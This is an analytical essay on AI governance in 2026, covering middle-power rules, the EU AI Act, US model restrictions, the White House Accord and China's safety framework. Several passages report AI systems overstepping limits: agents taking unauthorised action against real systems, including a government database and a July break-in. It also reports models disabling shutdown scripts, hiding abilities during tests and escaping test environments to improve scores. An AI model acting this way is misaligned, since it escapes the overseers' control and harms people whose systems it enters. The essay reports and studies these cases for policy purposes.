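In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration held back the release of new AI models by two American companies, while its officials told other governments that the United States rejected global governance of AI. A domestic measure like this is usually politically harder than signing a declaration, because companies lose sales and know the government is responsible. The United States has restricted frontier models more firmly than its diplomacy suggests, while many of the middle powers that call for control of frontier AI have no binding rules for the companies that build it.

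### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

The best evidence on the middle powers comes from an August 2026 working paper by Schwab and colleagues, which maps the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions. They chose places that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers, and also considered regional spread and which languages they could read. They counted a developer as frontier if outside estimates put the training of at least one of its models at 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more, so the sample includes France and Canada even though Mistral and Cohere are based there. The others are Australia, Brazil, Britain, Chile, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the EU.

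Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute books and regulators' websites for four kinds of rule: duties to assess large-scale risks, duties to test models, prohibitions (along with monitoring for serious incidents), and duties to report such incidents. A text counted only if it defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or dealt with a danger specific to such AI. The researchers recorded an absence where a completed search found nothing. Language models helped to extract most of the records. The researchers checked every record against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

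The final set contains 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, with 382 relevant provisions. Only 85 of the provisions are binding, and more than half of those come from the EU and Brazil. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

These findings make the September call for control of frontier AI look less convincing. Seven of the first 20 countries to sign it are in the sample: Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Their leaders asked for mandatory testing before deployment, but at the end of July only Germany, through EU law, required developers of the most capable models to test them. South Africa had withdrawn its draft AI policy in April and had no relevant rule of any kind. The leaders also wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents. Within the sample, only EU law requires the provider of a model to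 report one. Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into a government database, has only guidance.

Each of these countries can pass such a law without US permission. A small country might fear that developers would leave its market rather than comply, which is a reasonable worry for Kenya but less so for Canada.

Britain's twelve binding provisions are all in two statutes, on online safety and on crime, and none places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Its AI Security Institute has no statutory powers and tests the models that companies choose to submit. In July the institute reported nineteen events, over ten test runs, in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems and people. It could publish that finding but could not order a developer to change anything. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on its findings.

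### What the prohibitions cover

Of the 382 provisions, 127 prohibit something: 90 prohibit a use of AI, 24 prohibit a capability, and 13 prohibit a harmful outcome regardless of its cause. Schwab and colleagues compared these prohibitions with the seven domains from The Future Society's London session on red lines, and the coverage is very uneven.

| Domain | Prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions |
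|---|---|
| Manipulation and children's safety | Common, often as extensions of criminal or online-safety law |
| Human rights and justice | Fifteen: twelve on surveillance, three on AI displacing judges |
| Loss of control | Found in the Emirates, Australia, India and the EU; nearly three quarters are Emirati |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | One |
| Offensive hacking | None |
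| AI control of critical infrastructure | None |
| Autonomous weapons | Outside the study, which leaves out defence |

Most of what governments have prohibited in AI was already illegal in another form. Sexual images of children, for example, were illegal before AI could generate them, so legislatures only had to amend an existing offence that police already knew how to enforce. Legislatures have no existing offence to extend to an AI model that copies itself.

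Where rules on loss of control do exist, they have little in common. Emirati ethics principles say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks its agencies about limits on self-replication and a switch that can stop a system in real time. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's code of practice for developers includes an obligation not to proceed with a model in some circumstances. No two of these share a threshold or trigger, and none of the 127 prohibitions specifies a capability level at which it takes effect.

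The international debate on red lines is largely about levels of capability that developers would have to test for before release. Schwab and colleagues conclude that national law could provide little of the basis for an agreement on red lines. They also found that the strictest rules are the hardest to enforce, with 27 of the 39 absolute bans naming no means of detecting a breach. About half of the bans on uses are legally binding, but only a fifth of the bans on capabilities are.

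Part of the mismatch depends on which domains are on the list. The red-lines campaign's six domains cover 43% of the prohibitions. The London list covers 54%, mainly because it includes human rights and so covers more of the surveillance rules, eight of them from the EU's AI Act. Adding surveillance to the campaign's six domains would bring in more existing law but no rule on what models can do.

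The method also makes the gaps look wider than they are. Hacking is a crime in most countries whether or not the hacker uses AI, but the study counts only laws that address AI. So "none" fairly describes the rules on what a model can do, but is misleading about the rules on what people may do with it. The study also omits national security, where governments may have unpublished rules on the most dangerous capabilities.

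The wording of a rule does not always show its force. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The EU scored high partly because the researchers took much of their framework from EU law. The sample was not random, and a government with more provisions is not necessarily stricter. One of the researchers works for The Future Society, which co-led the red-lines campaign, though the finding does little to support the campaign.

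### The EU's legal red lines

The EU has the largest set of binding AI prohibitions in the sample. Article 5 of its AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, bans AI systems that seriously harm people by manipulating them or by exploiting their age, disability or poverty. It also bans social scoring and predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime. Companies may not scrape facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases, infer emotions at work or school, or use biometric data to deduce a person's political opinions or other sensitive traits. The police may not use live facial recognition in public places. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

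Several of these bans have exceptions. For example, the police may use live facial recognition to look for a missing person or prevent a terrorist attack, and employers may infer emotions for medical or safety reasons. Schwab and colleagues class 90% of the EU's prohibitions as conditional, so most are not strict red lines, which would hold under all circumstances. European governments still gave something up by adopting the bans, since the one on facial recognition restricts their own police. They gave up much less on frontier AI, because no leading developer depends on social scoring for its income.

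In July 2026 the EU delayed other parts of the Act through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that the package moved the deadlines for high-risk systems, which the Act permits under conditions, to December 2027 and August 2028. Software that screens job applicants is one example. The prohibitions had already applied for 17 months by then, and new transparency duties took effect in August as planned. Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, takes the repeated delays as a sign that the Act has faltered and that enforcing it against frontier developers would be politically fragile. The delay does show that European governments will ease a binding rule before companies have to comply with it, and the rules for frontier developers are newer and less tested than the bans.

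None of the prohibited practices is about loss of control. A company could build a model that resists shutdown without breaking Article 5, as long as nobody used the model for a prohibited practice. The Act deals with that danger in another chapter, which generally requires developers of models above a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations to assess systemic risks, test the models by attacking them, and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Office can demand information, run its own tests, and order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

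That power of withdrawal is the closest thing in EU law to a halt, but an official has to decide to use it. The details are in a code of practice, which treats loss of control as a systemic risk and binds only the companies that sign it. The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give such a code general validity.

Experts disagree about whether these duties change models outside Europe. Schwab and colleagues report the argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and simply give European customers more paperwork. Another argument is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself and that making a separate version for each market costs too much, so companies that sign will follow the code worldwide. The second argument works better for safeguards that developers train into a model than for reports they file about it.

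### American restrictions and the White House Accord

The American restrictions began with the June order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, so OpenAI had to delay the full release and divide access into restricted tiers.

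In effect, the government applied a threshold. Officials stepped in over one model and treated a second model at about the same level similarly. This limit applied to two of the country's most important companies and took products off the market, which no summit declaration has ever done. It is hard to reconcile with JD Vance's warning in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

The restrictions limited who could use the models, but both companies could go on building stronger ones. The order to Anthropic was based on export controls, which exist to keep technology out of foreign hands. The administration published few rules, so developers could not tell in advance what level of capability would lead to a restriction, and officials could lift restrictions whenever they liked. They later let Anthropic restore access.

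The firmest American law on frontier developers is a state law, California's SB 53. Since January 2026, it has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. This makes part of what companies promised at the Seoul summit a legal duty, although each company still writes its own framework.

At the federal level, President Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Six days earlier, Michael Kratsios had warned the Security Council against a drift towards global governance. The accord includes promises about internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board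 to oversee AI safety and used the occasion to back more data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, because the companies did accept outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies are to hire the auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for standards on internal controls and for board reviews. The auditors may therefore start work before there is a standard to audit against.

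AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, as companies in most industries do, so this alone does not discredit the audits. Financial auditors, however, work to standards backed by law, and a company that misleads them may be committing a crime. An AI auditor can determine whether a company followed its own controls, but has no agreed limit to enforce.

Several outside experts told Fortune that the July break-in may have reached the "critical" level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Nolan wrote at the end of July that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did. The company chose on its own to deactivate and encrypt the research model involved, and nobody else had the authority to say whether the promise to halt development applied.

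The accord could still become binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering turning it into regulation. Google and Meta have also joined it, though they stayed out of the Paris Call in November. This may be because the American government, unlike the French, can hold back their products.

### China's Framework 3.0

China's newest guidance on AI safety describes the dangers of frontier models more frankly than most summit declarations do. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, issued it on 14 September 2026 as the third version of a framework that it has updated every year since 2024. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says the committee worked under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

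TC260 warns in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that AI is beginning to accelerate through recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction escape their control. The framework describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, models that hid their abilities when they recognised a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. The last case closely resembles the break-in at Hugging Face. One of the framework's five governing principles is to prevent loss of control and keep AI always under human control. The committee also wants researchers to work on shared principles for catastrophic risks.

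In the same document, though, the committee calls innovation and development the first priority, and asks regulators to leave room for companies to make mistakes and correct them. It also treats access to American technology as part of AI safety, since its list of safety risks includes other countries using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software.

None of this is binding in itself. In an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes the framework as a non-mandatory measuring stick that regulators can use to judge a company's conduct. The interviewer mentions "red lines" on downloading and using open-source models, but because the framework is voluntary, these are closer to strong advice than to prohibitions.

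China's binding rules mostly concern other matters. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that stricter enforcement this year has centred on labelling AI-generated content and on new sector-specific rules. According to Mills, the Cyberspace Administration penalised apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the labelling rules. Labels help people recognise fake videos but don't prevent a model from disabling its own shutdown script.

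Guidance can turn into firmer rules. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treated the previous version of the framework as a roadmap for future technical standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that, after its rules on generative AI, the regulator kept its influence through the committee's annual updates rather than rushing into new binding law. The government has since begun writing specific rules for AI agents, partly to ensure that users can still decide what their agents do, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026).

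The lack of a law is also weaker evidence in China than elsewhere, because a Chinese developer would take a considerable risk by ignoring a document from its own regulator, as a Japanese developer would. But nothing in the framework resembles a government's action in June to keep a finished Anthropic model from its users.

### Accepting limits and refusing treaties

A state can restrict a technology while refusing to let other states hold it to the restriction. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. In 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty that would have made the ban permanent, but the country did not resume testing. The American government has likewise restricted its own AI companies while rejecting global governance of AI.

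Governments have several reasons to prefer domestic limits on AI to international ones. A government can lift a domestic limit when a rival catches up, exempt its own army, and enforce the limit without showing foreign inspectors how its best models work. It can also design the limit to keep an advantage over foreigners, as the United States does with its export controls. An international limit on the same models would take most of these options away. So a government that refuses an international limit may object to limits in general or only to sharing control over them.

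For the Trump administration, the second explanation now fits better than the first. Its refusal to sign in Paris and its statements at the UN are good evidence that it will not give an international body authority over American companies, but they do not show that it would never stop those companies from releasing an AI system, because it has already done so. Neither the summer restrictions nor the accord suggests that it would stop them from building one.

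China's record calls for nearly the opposite correction. The day after the framework came out, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that Beijing had always supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). China has also signed three of the four main summit declarations. But its published rules on loss of control remain voluntary, so its support for global governance is weak evidence of what it would make Chinese developers give up. The middle powers' signatures are similarly weak evidence wherever a government has called for mandatory testing worldwide but not required it at home. The EU's own law, by contrast, already went much further than the Paris statement its leaders signed.

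Domestic limits are still hard to verify. The United States and China could each restrict their own developers, publish the rules and tell each other when they apply them, without an international body overseeing them. But neither could be sure that the other had not secretly relaxed its rules.
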